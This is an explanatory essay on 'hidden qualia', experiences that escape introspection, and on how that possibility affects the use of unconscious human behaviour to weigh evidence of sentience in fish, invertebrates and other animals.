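# Hidden qualia and the evidence for consciousness: could experiences beyond introspection change what counts as an indicator?

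## What are hidden qualia?

Hidden qualia are experiences that a person has but cannot detect through introspection. In *Hidden Qualia*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that nobody has good grounds for denying that people have them. If they do, someone who reports no experience of doing something may still have had one. For example, suppose a woman drives home along a familiar road while thinking about a quarrel at work. She stops at the lights, brakes for a lorry and takes the correct exit. When she parks, her passenger asks whether she saw the lorry. She says she didn't, and that she remembers nothing of the road. Most people would conclude that she drove without experiencing the drive.

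Scientists who study consciousness reason in much the same way. The philosopher David Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, describes their method as a search for some property of the brain that is present whenever subjects report a given experience and absent whenever they deny it. Brain activity that pain shares with sensations of heat cannot be what makes a state painful, on this method, because the same activity occurs in people who say they are not in pain. That step takes the denials at face value. If some of those people were in pain and could not tell, the activity is back among the candidates. (Papineau's own worry in that paper is a different one: he thinks that even accurate reports would leave too many properties that fit them equally well.)

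The answer matters for deciding which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Jonathan Birch (2022) and many others give higher priority to interests whose frustration a being consciously experiences. People who ask whether a crab or a fish has experiences often discount some of its behaviour because humans sometimes behave that way and report feeling nothing. If those humans did have experiences that they couldn't introspect, their reports would not be a good reason to discount the animal's behaviour.

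### Experience, introspection and access

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Sipping hot coffee feels like something, while having your liver break down the caffeine presumably doesn't. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. He thinks we can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain.

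Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the feel of a stubbed toe, a sip of fresh coffee or the Northern Lights, to use examples from Amy Kind's *Qualia* (2026). Philosophers differ widely in how much theory they include in the word's meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Michael Tye distinguishes four uses. They range from the character of experience in general to a much narrower notion, which he finds in Daniel Dennett, that covers only qualities that are non-physical, impossible to describe and known without possibility of error. Shiller includes none of that theory in his definition. He defines qualia by the standard examples, as whatever kind of quality belongs to experiences of redness, pain, satisfaction and déjà vu, and leaves what else is true of them to investigation.

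Tye's opening definition of "qualia" covers only those aspects of mental life that are accessible to introspection, and Kind observes that philosophers often make introspectability part of what the word means. On that usage, a hidden quale is a contradiction in terms. But a definition seems unable to settle whether there are felt qualities that introspection misses, because we could use another word for them and ask the same question.

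Introspection is the capacity to form beliefs about one's own current mental states directly, without outside evidence. If a doctor asks whether the ache in your knee is dull or sharp, you can answer without looking at the knee. But if your sister points out that you have been snapping at everyone all evening and you conclude that you must be angry, you are inferring your anger from your behaviour, not introspecting it. Kind describes introspection as roughly a form of inner perception, but adds that not everyone understands it this way.

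Cognitive access is a state's availability for reasoning, report and the control of action. If you see rain at the window, for example, you can use what you see to call off the picnic, fetch an umbrella or tell the others. Experimenters rely most on report. Block gives it the least weight of the three in his account of access, though he grants that it is often the best practical guide. A toddler who has no word for rain may still act sensibly on seeing it.

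An example from Block helps to distinguish access from introspection, which people easily confuse. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. Block thinks that you were hearing the drill all along and that at noon you gained access to what you heard. He then distinguishes realising that there is a noise outside from realising that you are hearing, and have been hearing, a noise. Only the second realisation comes from introspection, because you can notice a noise in the street without thinking about your own mind. People usually act on what they see and hear without forming any opinion about their own seeing and hearing.

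### Shiller's definition

Shiller defines qualia as hidden if introspection does not dispose their subject to form or change any belief about them. He takes the term "hidden qualia" from Papineau's 2002 book *Thinking About Consciousness*.

The word "dispose" means that an experience isn't hidden just because it goes unnoticed. People can sometimes recall an experience that they did not introspect at the time. Papineau used this fact to argue against one family of theories of consciousness, as *Papineau on the actualist HOT theory of consciousness* recounts. Such an experience need not have been hidden, because its subject may have been able to introspect it and just been thinking about something else. The word "alter" covers another case. Suppose a neuroscientist already believes, on theoretical grounds, that her cerebellum produces feelings. Those feelings are hidden if introspection would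 not make her any more or less confident in that belief. Shiller says that a quale known only from the study of brain scans would count as hidden. However, he does not require introspectible qualia to cause beliefs. Some philosophers hold that qualia have no effects on the brain, and even such qualia would not be hidden if their subject were still disposed to form beliefs about them when she introspected.

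Hidden qualia are supposed to be felt, though "hidden" can sound like "unconscious". For Shiller, they contribute to what it is like to be the person who has them, and they can be as vivid as any others. He distinguishes them from what Peter Carruthers has called unconscious experiences, which on Carruthers's account make no difference to what it is like to be anyone. A hidden toothache would therefore hurt, but the sufferer would not believe that it hurt or mention it to the dentist. The definition also allows the pain to affect what she does, so she might chew on the other side.

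Shiller's explanation of how a tooth could hurt without its owner being able to tell rests on two assumptions. He calls them popular but open to reasonable doubt, and he does not try to prove them. The first is that a mental state is conscious, in one important sense, if and only if it has a phenomenal character, a way it feels. Dennett and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano would reject this. On Graziano's view, people ascribe phenomenal character to their mental states as part of an oversimplified model of how their own minds work, and nothing real fits that model, so there are no qualia, hidden or otherwise.

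Shiller also assumes that qualia do not depend on beliefs about them, so being in pain does not even partly consist in believing that one is in pain. David Rosenthal and Carruthers reject this because they hold higher-order theories, on which a state feels like something only if the mind also represents that state. On their view, a toothache is not felt if the person who has it is in no position to think about it.

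Anyone who sides with Rosenthal or Dennett can therefore reject the idea of hidden qualia outright. The two assumptions also don't establish it on their own. Qualia and beliefs might be separate things that always occur together, perhaps by some law, so Shiller needs further arguments to make it likely that one sometimes occurs without the other. He points out a tension in an ordinary picture of the mind, on which qualia are real, are wholly distinct from our beliefs about them, and never escape introspection. He thinks it reasonable to give up one of these claims to save the rest. The third has the least support once the other two are accepted, because if qualia are distinct from our beliefs about them, we need an explanation of why those beliefs never miss any.

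### What could be wrong with "I didn't see it"

The driver said she did not see the lorry. Suppose there was an experience of the lorry anyway. This could be true in at least four ways, which call for quite different evidence.

She may have under-reported. In that case, she saw the lorry and faintly remembers a large grey shape, but says "no" because she thinks her friend is asking about something more definite. A more patient question ("not even a shape?") would get her to mention it. Her introspection and memory both worked, but her answer left the experience out.

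Another possibility is that she forgot. She saw the lorry plainly as she braked and would have said so then, but the memory was gone by the time she parked. Shiller makes the same point about sleep, which is known to affect memory. People forget even their dreams quickly, so remembering nothing in the morning is poor evidence that they experienced nothing in the deepest stages of sleep. The remedy is to ask people sooner, before they forget.

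Asking sooner has its own drawback, though. Block notes that attending to the feel of the shirt on your neck changes the experience by moving it from background to foreground. If the friend had asked "do you see that lorry?" as they approached it, the driver would have turned her attention to it and answered yes. Her answer would describe what she saw after hearing the question, and would not quite prove that she had been seeing the lorry a second earlier.

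Hidden qualia in the strict sense would require a stranger case. Suppose the friend asks just as the driver brakes. The driver attends as hard as she can, her memory is working, and she answers candidly, but she finds nothing in her mind except the quarrel. Yet she is having a visual experience of the lorry, as vivid as any other, which no better or earlier question would reveal. Real drivers can describe the traffic in front of them when asked, so the familiar blank at the end of a commute is no evidence for hidden qualia. Forgetting or inattention explains it at least as well. A serious candidate would have to come from people who keep denying an experience while they are performing the task.

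The remaining possibility is that the experience belonged to someone or something other than the driver. The part of her brain that was steering the car may be a conscious subsystem whose experiences are not hers. Her report that she did not see the lorry would then be true, but it would be a mistake to infer that there was no experience of the lorry. Block takes this possibility seriously enough to mention that each hemisphere of the brain might be separately conscious, and that some subsystems might have experiences but lack the machinery for reasoning or reporting that would give anyone access to them.

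Writers do not always distinguish strictly hidden qualia from conscious subsystems. Coefficient Giving's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017) uses "hidden qualia" as an umbrella term that may also cover hidden conscious subjects. Shiller does distinguish the two. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017* (2017), he regards his own proposal as the stronger one because it concerns qualia that are part of the speaking person's experience, even though she cannot introspect them accurately. The distinction matters a good deal when asking whether a particular patient suffered during an operation, because the pain might have belonged to a subsystem rather than to her. It does not matter when asking whether braking for a lorry ever involves visual experience, since the answer is yes in either case.

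In the same conversation, Shiller compared hidden qualia to colour in peripheral vision. People take their whole visual field to be in colour, yet the eye gathers no colour information at the far edges. Block suggests waving a coloured object near your ear. At the right spot, you will see it move but struggle to say what colour it is. Shiller calls the case only somewhat analogous, and the error does run the other way, since people here attribute too much to their experience, whereas hidden qualia would be something they leave out. The finding also concerns what the eye samples, so someone might reply that the brain fills in the colour and the edges do look coloured. The comparison mainly helps to weaken the conviction that one's own experience is easy to know.

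### Partially hidden qualia

Shiller describes some qualia as partially hidden, meaning that their subject can detect them only with effort or in the right circumstances. They fall between the experiences that people report easily and those that they could never report. His example is the hum of the air conditioning during an absorbing lecture. The hum may have no effect on what you believe about your experience while you follow the speaker, but you would notice it if you attended to it. Block's drill is another example, and perhaps the driver's lorry is too, as the story is usually told.

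Shiller acknowledges that people dispute whether such sounds are felt before anyone attends to them. At noon you realise that the drill has been going for some time. You could realise this whether you had been hearing it all morning or your ears and brain had registered the noise without any experience and only then passed the information on. Block grants that introspection is not the last word on such cases, but he calls it the first word and thinks the burden of proof falls on those who say that experience and access always coincide.

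The Coefficient Giving report describes a similar case but interprets it the opposite way. In its hypothetical example, a soccer player sprains his ankle, doesn't notice for five seconds, and then feels a rush of pain. The report treats those five seconds as nociception, the detection and processing of bodily damage, with no pain yet. It expresses uncertainty about whether to care if this is all that happens when a fish gets hurt. But it also calls hidden qualia coherent and at least plausible, and adds a caveat about them to its discussion of unfelt nociception. That caveat matters here because, if Block is right about the drill and the ankle case is like it, the five seconds were painful and are a poor model of an injury that nobody feels.

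## How do people infer consciousness from features that humans sometimes show unconsciously?

Nobody can ask a trout whether a hook hurts. People who want to know usually argue by analogy with humans:

1. Humans show feature F.
2. Humans are conscious.
3. Trout also show F.
4. So trout are probably conscious.

A feature that someone uses in this way is an indicator feature. It might be a behaviour, such as guarding a wound, or a capacity, such as learning to avoid the place where the injury happened. It might also be a piece of anatomy, such as nociceptors, the cells that detect bodily damage.

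Luke Muehlhauser discusses this argument at length in his 2017 report on moral patienthood for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He thinks he relies on such an analogy even to infer that his mother is conscious. He can't observe her consciousness, but she talks about it and reacts to things as he does, and her brain is almost identical to his. The analogy is weaker for a chimpanzee, weaker still for a pig, and weakest for a fish.

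The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a similar argument, inference to the best explanation. When other people cut their hands, they cry out and later put on a bandage. The simplest explanation is that the cut hurts, although they could be robots built to behave that way. If you opened their heads and found radio receivers tuned to a robotics factory, you would have to give up that explanation. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater because it cancels an inference that was reasonable until then.

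### Why shared features need weights

Counting similarities between two animals is a weak way to infer that they share another trait. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Gary Varner's example of a bad argument, which concludes that cattle probably hatch from eggs because turkeys do, and both are warm-blooded, have limited stereoscopic vision and are eaten by humans. Adding hearts, lungs and bones to the list would not improve the argument, because we know how birds and mammals reproduce and none of the shared features is relevant. Varner concludes that we need a "guiding theory" to tell us which similarities matter.

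We have a guiding theory for reproduction, but Muehlhauser says he doesn't know what the guiding theory for consciousness should be. He therefore drew up a deliberately broad table of about forty features for eight kinds of organism, including humans, chickens, rainbow trout, fruit flies and the bacterium *E. coli*. Readers could then ignore any features that their own theory made irrelevant.

Muehlhauser also added a column headed "Function sometimes executed non-consciously in humans?" This offers a way to weigh features without first settling on a theory of consciousness. A feature looks like a good indicator if people show it only when they are conscious of it, and a poorer one if they also show it when they aren't. His possible examples of the poorer kind include sleepwalking, driving while daydreaming, and a patient who picked up a cup and drank from it during a seizure. He wonders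 whether fish might be "sleepwalking" all the time.

The table settles very little. Muehlhauser left most of its cells blank for lack of time, filled many others from a single study that he had not read closely, and had no expert check them. In the column about humans, he entered "No" for reporting the details of one's experiences to scientists. That answer was almost inevitable, because nobody would choose a person describing an experience as an example of someone without one.

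### The discount argument

The reasoning behind that column is the discount argument:

1. Humans sometimes show feature F while reporting no experience that goes with it.
2. When they report no such experience, they have none.
3. So humans sometimes show F without experience.
4. A feature that humans sometimes show without experience is weaker evidence of consciousness than one that they show only with experience.
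5. So F is weaker evidence that an animal is conscious than a feature that humans show only with experience.

A feature that humans sometimes show unconsciously can still be some evidence of consciousness, just as a cough is some evidence of flu even though people without flu often cough. Muehlhauser likewise says only that features of this kind are not "particularly compelling" evidence without a further argument.

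Muehlhauser then raises a doubt about this argument. Suppose we observe feature A (say, making plans for next week) in humans only with conscious accompaniments, and feature B (say, steering around a chair) sometimes without them. A then seems to be the better indicator of consciousness. But if hidden qualia exist, he writes, "perhaps our observations of B 'without conscious accompaniments' are mistaken". B may have been accompanied by an experience that was not accessible to introspection. The people who steered around the chair may have consciously seen it without being able to tell that they had.

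This is an objection to step 2. It doesn't affect step 1, because those people did report nothing, and it doesn't affect step 4 either. If step 2 fails for B, the human cases no longer give us a reason to rank A above B, though that doesn't show that B is as good an indicator as A. Muehlhauser says "perhaps", and the point is among several impressions he shares without defending.

Step 2 would also fail if people under-reported or forgot what they saw, or if the experience belonged to a conscious subsystem, as the driver's experience might have.

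Muehlhauser has other reasons to distrust common indicators of consciousness, and these would still hold if humans had hidden qualia. The gut's nervous system and short computer programs have many of these features. A slime mould, which has no neurons, can store memories, escape from traps and solve mazes. Anyone confident that slime moulds feel nothing has a reason, independent of human reports, to discount maze-solving as evidence of consciousness.

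### Fifty-three features and the word "unconscious"

Muehlhauser suggested that a large reference work on such features would be useful, and Rethink Priorities set out to build one. Its researchers chose 53 features that might indicate a capacity for good or bad experiences, and spent ten months looking for evidence of them in 18 groups of organisms. Twelve of the groups are invertebrates, including honey bees, crabs, octopuses and a nematode worm. For comparison, they added cows, chickens and humans at one end and plants, protists and bacteria-like organisms at the other. They made most of their judgements on a four-point scale from "likely no" (a probability of up to 25%) to "likely yes" (75% or more).

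Rethink Priorities also used the same scale to rate whether humans can perform each feature unconsciously. Its introduction to the table says that a positive answer "might be a good defeater" for the feature. In a companion report, also for Rethink Priorities, Daniela Waldhorn goes further and says that such a feature may, by itself, provide no evidence of consciousness. That seems too strong, since a cough is evidence of flu even though people can cough without having it. Waldhorn herself stresses that a function that can run unconsciously need not usually do so, and that what holds for one version of an ability may not hold for another. For example, people read single words without meaning to, but nobody has shown that they can read a long philosophy text that way. She also quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who compared such findings to the discovery that you can hot-wire a car, which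 is useful to know but doesn't make keys useless.

Waldhorn found that almost all the reactions to harmful stimuli, along with simple kinds of learning, were the most likely to happen unconsciously. Those kinds of learning include habituation (no longer responding to something that keeps happening) and classical conditioning (learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell and food). In *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, Jason Schukraft similarly rates habituation and classical conditioning as poor evidence, and prefers long-lasting changes in behaviour that keep an animal away from harm.

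A good deal depends here on what "unconscious" means. Waldhorn counts a function as unconscious when people may not claim to have intended it and may not report being aware of it. Neither condition mentions experience. And when she lists the functions that are *especially* likely to operate unconsciously, she requires only that they be unintended, and allows that people may be able to report them. Jerking your hand off a hot stove would qualify, though it certainly hurts. In that example the feeling is present and simply isn't what moves the hand. (In people with paralysis from the neck down, as Rethink Priorities notes elsewhere, spinal reflexes can occur without any conscious perception.)

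Muehlhauser mentions habitual driving among the things that people arguably do without conscious awareness. Waldhorn refuses to call it unconscious, because the driver knows where she is going and can change her route. They may still agree about what it is like to be the driver. But someone who used both lists would give driving two different weights as an indicator of consciousness, only because the lists define "unconscious" differently.

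### Red herrings in the study of fish pain

Mason and Lavery (2022) make the most thorough use of the discount argument in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* They try to identify "red herrings", responses that researchers should stop citing as evidence of sentience. To find them, they looked for responses in four kinds of subject (abbreviated S.P.U.D.) that they assume lack experience: spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and protozoa, humans who are unaware of a stimulus, and decerebrate animals, which have lost the upper parts of the brain.

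These subjects can do a lot. When injured, a decerebrate rat will cry out, turn to the wound and lick it, though it goes back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. Morphine weakens the tail-flick of a rat whose spinal cord no longer connects to its brain, and such a rat can learn to hold its leg up to avoid shocks. The leaves of the sensitive mimosa close less readily near a lit match after being sprayed with the anaesthetic lidocaine. Sleeping people can learn that one stimulus predicts another.

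Many of the standard arguments for fish pain rely on behaviour of just this sort. Fish tend their wounds, react less when they have had painkillers, and learn to escape from places where they have received shocks. Mason and Lavery conclude that none of this would move a sceptic, who could reply that a fish might do it all and be no more sentient than a potato. They add that piling up such responses does not help, because features that fit unawareness as well as they fit awareness are worth little "regardless of how numerous they are". This is right about features that fit both equally well. But a sleeper who manages to learn something shows only that the learning is possible in sleep, and it might still be much more common, or much better, in subjects who are awake and aware. (Mason and Lavery are not arguing for neglect. They treat fish as though they were sentient, as a precaution.)

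Mason and Lavery also use unaware humans to pick out better indicators. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can reach around an obstacle that they say they cannot see, but fail if they have to wait two seconds before reaching. Mason and Lavery therefore think tasks that need working memory are promising. They also see promise in experiments in which animals report their own state. For example, rats trained to press one lever when they have an alcohol hangover and another when they don't will choose the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal. Since unaware humans can also make some correct choices, Mason and Lavery suggest requiring animals to be correct more than 90% of the time, well above the 60 or 70% that such people manage at best.

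Hidden qualia could undermine the evidence from unaware humans, but these humans are only one of the four groups, and Mason and Lavery say explicitly that their evidence does not rest on them alone. Most of the red herrings also turn up in plants, spinal cords or decerebrate animals. The case against the spinal cord, however, also relies partly on human testimony. One reason for thinking that a severed cord feels nothing is that people with this kind of damage report that their consciousness is unimpaired. But if the cord were a conscious subsystem, the patient could not report what it felt.

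Mason and Lavery acknowledge that they are making an assumption about the unaware humans. They note that some subjects may have had a low level of residual awareness, and that it is hard to tell an experience that never happened from one that the subject forgot. They also allow that phenomenal consciousness may occur without introspection and perhaps without any cognitive access, and they say that an animal that fails tests for these may still be sentient. Yet when a human fails to report a stimulus, they assume that the human did not experience it. They may be right to treat the two cases differently, since a human can at least understand the question. But on their own account of consciousness, a human who reports no experience could still have had one.

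A version of the discount argument also applies to emotion. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) reports the animal-welfare scientist Marian Dawkins's complaint that her colleagues find evidence of an emotional state in an animal and too quickly conclude that the animal feels it. Browning and Birch agree that this inference is unjustified, because some human emotional states are unconscious. They also admit that researchers are much worse at separating felt from unfelt emotion than conscious from unconscious vision, because they have no equivalent for emotion of the standard laboratory methods for hiding a picture from awareness. The human evidence is therefore weakest for feelings that are good or bad, which matter most for welfare.

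### Same effect, same cause

Michael Tye puts the burden of proof on those who deny that an animal feels pain. In his book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, he starts from a rule he credits to Newton, that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. A harmful stimulus makes humans behave in a certain way because it makes them feel pain. If it makes a crab behave in the same way, we are entitled to prefer the view that the crab feels pain too, unless we have a defeater. A defeater is a reason to think that something is going on in the crab that conflicts with this explanation.

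Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that the rule is far too generous without its exception clause. Pain often causes humans to learn to avoid things. But researchers have also found learned avoidance in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, and in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Birch argues that it would be credulous to conclude "without further ado" that these feel pain, though he does not claim to know that they feel nothing.

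Tye concludes that the lack of a cortex is not a defeater, because some children born with little or no cortex seem, to the people who care for them, to recognise their families and respond with emotion. Birch takes Tye to be following an unstated principle that the lack of a structure is no defeater if humans without that structure still have experiences. If so, Tye needs to know which humans have experiences, just as the people who compile lists of indicators do. He attributes experiences more readily than they do, because he accepts that the children have experiences even though the children can't report any.

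The discount argument is a problem for the rule itself, not only for its exceptions. If a human behaviour sometimes comes from pain and sometimes from an unfelt process, we cannot use "same effect, same cause" to decide which of the two causes to assign to the crab. Hidden qualia would help Tye here. If the supposedly unfelt process were felt after all, the behaviour would come from an experience in both kinds of case, though not necessarily the same experience.

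Colin Klein, in a review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, complains instead that he can't tell whether a defeater should return us to agnosticism or give us a positive reason to deny that the animal feels anything. He also notes that many students of animal behaviour start from the opposite default. Morgan's Canon, a maxim of the ethologist C. Lloyd Morgan, forbids explaining what an animal does by a higher mental process if a lower one would account for it. People who follow the Canon will see each unconscious human performance as proof that a lower process is available, so the discount argument gives them most of their reason not to infer consciousness from similar behaviour in animals.

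### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Birch thinks that weighing indicators requires some theory, but that existing theories of consciousness are too contentious to settle the matter. He proposes assuming only that, all else being equal, consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to exercise on that stimulus than unconsciously perceiving it does. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis. Researchers would identify these abilities in humans and then look for them in other animals, such as bees.

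He has three tentative candidates. One is trace conditioning, a form of classical conditioning with a gap between the two events. For example, a tone sounds and stops, and a second later a puff of air hits your eye. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people learned to blink before the puff only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. When a distracting task kept people from noticing the relation, they could still learn if the two events overlapped, but not if there was a gap between them.

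The second candidate is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, and occasionally reversed the prediction. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adjusted within a block of 100 trials. People did not adjust when the researchers masked the arrowheads by showing another image so soon afterwards that the arrowheads were not consciously seen. Birch's remaining candidate is learning to connect information from different senses, but he calls the evidence for it inconclusive.

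The trace-conditioning result does not straightforwardly compare experience with its absence. Someone absorbed in a distracting task presumably still felt the air hitting her eye. She missed the connection between the puff and the tone, which is a fact about the world, and the experimenters learned this by asking her later. The arrowhead experiment comes closer to what the hypothesis requires.

Finding one of these abilities in bees would prove little, as Birch accepts, because bees might have the ability without the experience that accompanies it in humans. He therefore suggests that if a masking procedure stops bees from learning across a gap in time, researchers should check whether it also stops them from reversing what they have learned and from connecting smell with sight, while leaving simpler kinds of learning intact. If the abilities appear and disappear together, as they would in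 humans, Birch thinks that consciousness is the best explanation. Even though bees cannot report their experiences, this pattern would be evidence both that the abilities depend on consciousness in bees and that the masking had worked.

Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, apply similar reasoning to an experiment with two carrion crows. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained the birds to signal, after a delay of 2.5 seconds, whether a faint grey square had appeared on a screen, and interpreted the signals as reports of conscious vision. Crump and Birch imagine a critic objecting that humans also respond in sophisticated ways to things they do not consciously see. For example, a stop signal that people fail to see can still make them hold back a movement, so perhaps the crows' trained responses had nothing to do with experience either. Crump and Birch also point out that in masking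 experiments, a stimulus shown for long enough that people see it is also a stronger signal, which alone might explain why they learn more from it. They suggest looking for a sudden improvement at the same duration, perhaps 50 milliseconds, in many different tasks. The more varied the tasks, the harder it would be to attribute the improvement to signal strength.

Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, criticises the whole approach, arguing that rival theorists may all accept that consciousness facilitates something without agreeing on what. In his view, trace conditioning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories, so anyone who relies on it favours those theories without saying so. He also mentions, but does not pursue, a more basic worry. The facilitation hypothesis compares conscious with unconscious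 perception, and some philosophers deny that there is any unconscious perception. They suspect that people in the relevant experiments see the stimulus dimly but don't say so because they have a strict response criterion, meaning that they answer "yes, I saw it" only when an internal signal is quite strong.

A few human cases can greatly affect whether a feature counts as an indicator of consciousness, as trace conditioning shows. Birch included it in his list of indicators because people seemed unable to do it without awareness. Mason and Lavery class it as a red herring, partly because people have done it in their sleep, and Gottlieb cites the same finding when he calls the evidence for a link with awareness shaky. Mason and Lavery do leave open that learning the length of the gap between the stimuli may require awareness. But the sleep finding counts against trace conditioning as an indicator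 only if the sleepers had no experience of what they were learning about. If they had experiences that they couldn't introspect, the finding would be no reason to remove trace conditioning from Birch's list.

### From no report to no experience

All these arguments share the premise that when humans report no experience, they have none. Mason and Lavery state it as an assumption, and Waldhorn includes absence of report in her definition of "unconscious". Birch relies on it when he argues that consciousness must do something for cognition, since we can report what we perceive consciously but not what we perceive unconsciously. As Muehlhauser presents it, Tye's theory of consciousness implies that certain brain-damaged patients have no visual experience if we take their reports "at face value". Only Muehlhauser says outright that hidden qualia would make the premise false.

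People apply the premise only to those who can speak, understand the question and have no reason to lie. If such a person says that she saw nothing, it is natural to think that she would have mentioned an experience if she had had one. The silence of a crab or a baby is no evidence that it feels nothing, because neither can speak.

That thought takes two steps. From her answer we infer that she found no experience when she introspected, and from that we infer that she had none. Researchers can make the first step more reliable by asking promptly, offering her finer choices than yes and no, or inviting her to bet money on her guesses. People who feel that they saw nothing are often unwilling to bet, even when their guesses are good. These methods don't help with the second step, because if she had an experience that she could not introspect, she would still choose the lowest rating and decline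 to bet.

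## Is there reason to think that we have experiences we cannot introspect?

Shiller argues in three steps that nobody has good reason to deny hidden qualia. He argues first that they are possible, then that they probably exist, and finally that we cannot dismiss them on the grounds that we know our own experience intimately.

He starts with whether such experiences are possible, because many philosophers take it for granted that introspection can reach every quale. He explains that this seems obvious because we learned what qualia are from examples we could attend to and remember, such as pain and the look of red. But those examples don't show that we can introspect every quale, just as the fact that everyone you have telephoned had a telephone doesn't show that everyone has one.

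### Could an experience escape introspection altogether?

Two of Shiller's arguments use a sliding scale. The partially hidden hum of the air conditioning gets harder to notice as a lecture becomes more gripping, and harder still when a fire alarm goes off. If the hum can be part of what it is like to be you at each of these levels of difficulty, it seems arbitrary to say that it can't be at some further level. So Shiller thinks that qualia should also be possible at the end of the scale, where no amount of effort would let you notice them.

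The other scale measures what introspection leads you to believe. Looking at a rose, you might come to believe that you are having an experience of rose-red, of red, or of some colour, or just that you are having a visual experience. You might be certain of it or have only an inkling. Anyone who says that qualia must affect our beliefs seems to need to specify a minimum effect, and Shiller thinks that any minimum would be arbitrary. He concludes that there is no minimum, and that a quale therefore need not affect our beliefs at all.

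Both arguments go wrong at the last step. Someone could hold that every quale must be able to produce some belief, given enough effort, without saying how much effort or how definite a belief. This draws a line between some effect and none, which is not arbitrary even if there is no smallest effect, just as zero is not positive even though there is no smallest positive number.

Anyone who accepts these arguments up to the last step still admits that there could be experiences that a person could notice only faintly, and only after enormous effort. Someone with such an experience would tell an experimenter that she saw nothing. Whether her experience is completely hidden or almost completely hidden makes little difference to how much weight we should give her denial.

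A different argument, a version of which Papineau gave in 2002, is based on animals. Many philosophers think that a dog can be in pain but can't form beliefs about its own mental states, because it lacks either the concepts or the right kind of brain. If they are right, the dog's pain is hidden in Shiller's sense, so hidden qualia exist and are therefore possible. The same conclusion would follow if even one conscious animal of any kind could not introspect.

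The conclusion carries over less clearly to people. Tim Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity* (2015), accepts that creatures without introspection can have experiences. But he suggests that when a creature acquires introspection, it gains the ability to tell its experiences apart, at least in good conditions. On this view, the dog's pain can be hidden because the dog has no introspection at all, but it doesn't follow that a person who can introspect could be in pain without being able to tell.

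Shiller's remaining argument relies on Hume's dictum. In the version he uses, distinct things have no necessary connections to each other if we classify them by what they are like in themselves. Sunburn cannot exist without the sun, but only because we classify it by its cause, and the same red, sore skin could exist without any sun. If a toothache and the belief that one has a toothache are distinct in the relevant way, either could exist without the other.

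Beliefs complicate this argument, because many philosophers think that what a belief is about depends on its history or its relations to the world. Shiller replies that the argument still works if some part of the belief is distinct from the pain and can be classified intrinsically. He gives a similar reply to philosophers who think that a belief about a pain can contain the pain itself, arguing that the belief must also contain something else, without which the pain could occur.

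For anyone who already accepts that qualia do not partly consist in beliefs about them, this is the best of the four arguments. But it is so close to that assumption that it won't persuade a higher-order theorist. It also establishes possibility only in the broadest sense, which includes things that break the laws of nature. Shiller himself remarks that possibility is easy to establish. There might still be a law that ties every human experience to a disposition to notice it, much as a law ties lightning to thunder.

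### Would evolution have given us complete introspection?

Shiller argues that hidden qualia exist by comparing introspection with eyesight. Our eyes are good, but we cannot see ultraviolet light or an ant on a distant hill. Better eyes would have taken more resources to build and run, and our ancestors got by without them. Introspection also needs machinery, since a brain does not automatically form beliefs about its own states, and that machinery presumably takes resources too. So we should expect evolution to have equipped us to detect only the experiences that were worth knowing about. Shiller calls this the exceptionality argument, because introspection would be exceptional among our faculties if it missed nothing.

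Shiller doubts the reply that all our qualia are worth knowing about. If many animals have qualia that they can't introspect, they evidently manage without knowing about them. People may have more use for such knowledge, but nobody has explained why they would need to know about all their qualia.

Another reply is that complete introspection evolved as a by-product. Perhaps the mechanism that lets us notice a toothache automatically lets us notice everything else we feel. This is plausible if all experience arises in one place or in one way. But if qualia arise in different ways in different parts of the brain, evolution would have had to connect each part to introspection separately, and each connection would have had to be useful enough to survive. Shiller says that even a rearrangement of the brain that gave us perfect introspection with no drawbacks would not have spread unless selection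 favoured it. That is too strong, since traits that make no difference to survival can spread by chance, but complete introspection is very unlikely to have arisen that way.

The exceptionality argument has a larger gap. It makes it likely that a great deal happens in our brains that we can't introspect, which hardly anyone disputes. To infer hidden *qualia* from this, we also need to know that the brain produces experiences independently of the processes that let us notice them. Similarly, we can infer that a librarian with little time has probably left some books out of her catalogue, because books reach the shelves whether or not she catalogues them. If writing an entry brought the book into existence, her catalogue would be complete however few entries she wrote.

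Instruments can detect ultraviolet light that our eyes miss, but Muehlhauser points out in his report for Open Philanthropy that we have no equivalent for hidden qualia. Introspection can't reveal them, by definition, and we can't detect them from outside without a better understanding of consciousness. He still thinks Shiller's arguments for hidden qualia have some force, especially this one, though he says he has not examined them in detail.

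### How well does introspection do in practice?

Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect calmly and carefully. In a test he borrows from Dennett, people keep their eyes on a point in front of them, hold a playing card at arm's length just outside their field of view, and slowly bring it towards the centre. Most are astonished at how close it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. We see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet when Schwitzgebel asks people about their visual experience, most say that a wide area, perhaps thirty degrees across, looks sharp and detailed all at once. He suspects they make this mistake because, when they ask themselves whether an object looks clear, they move their eyes to it and then see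 it clearly.

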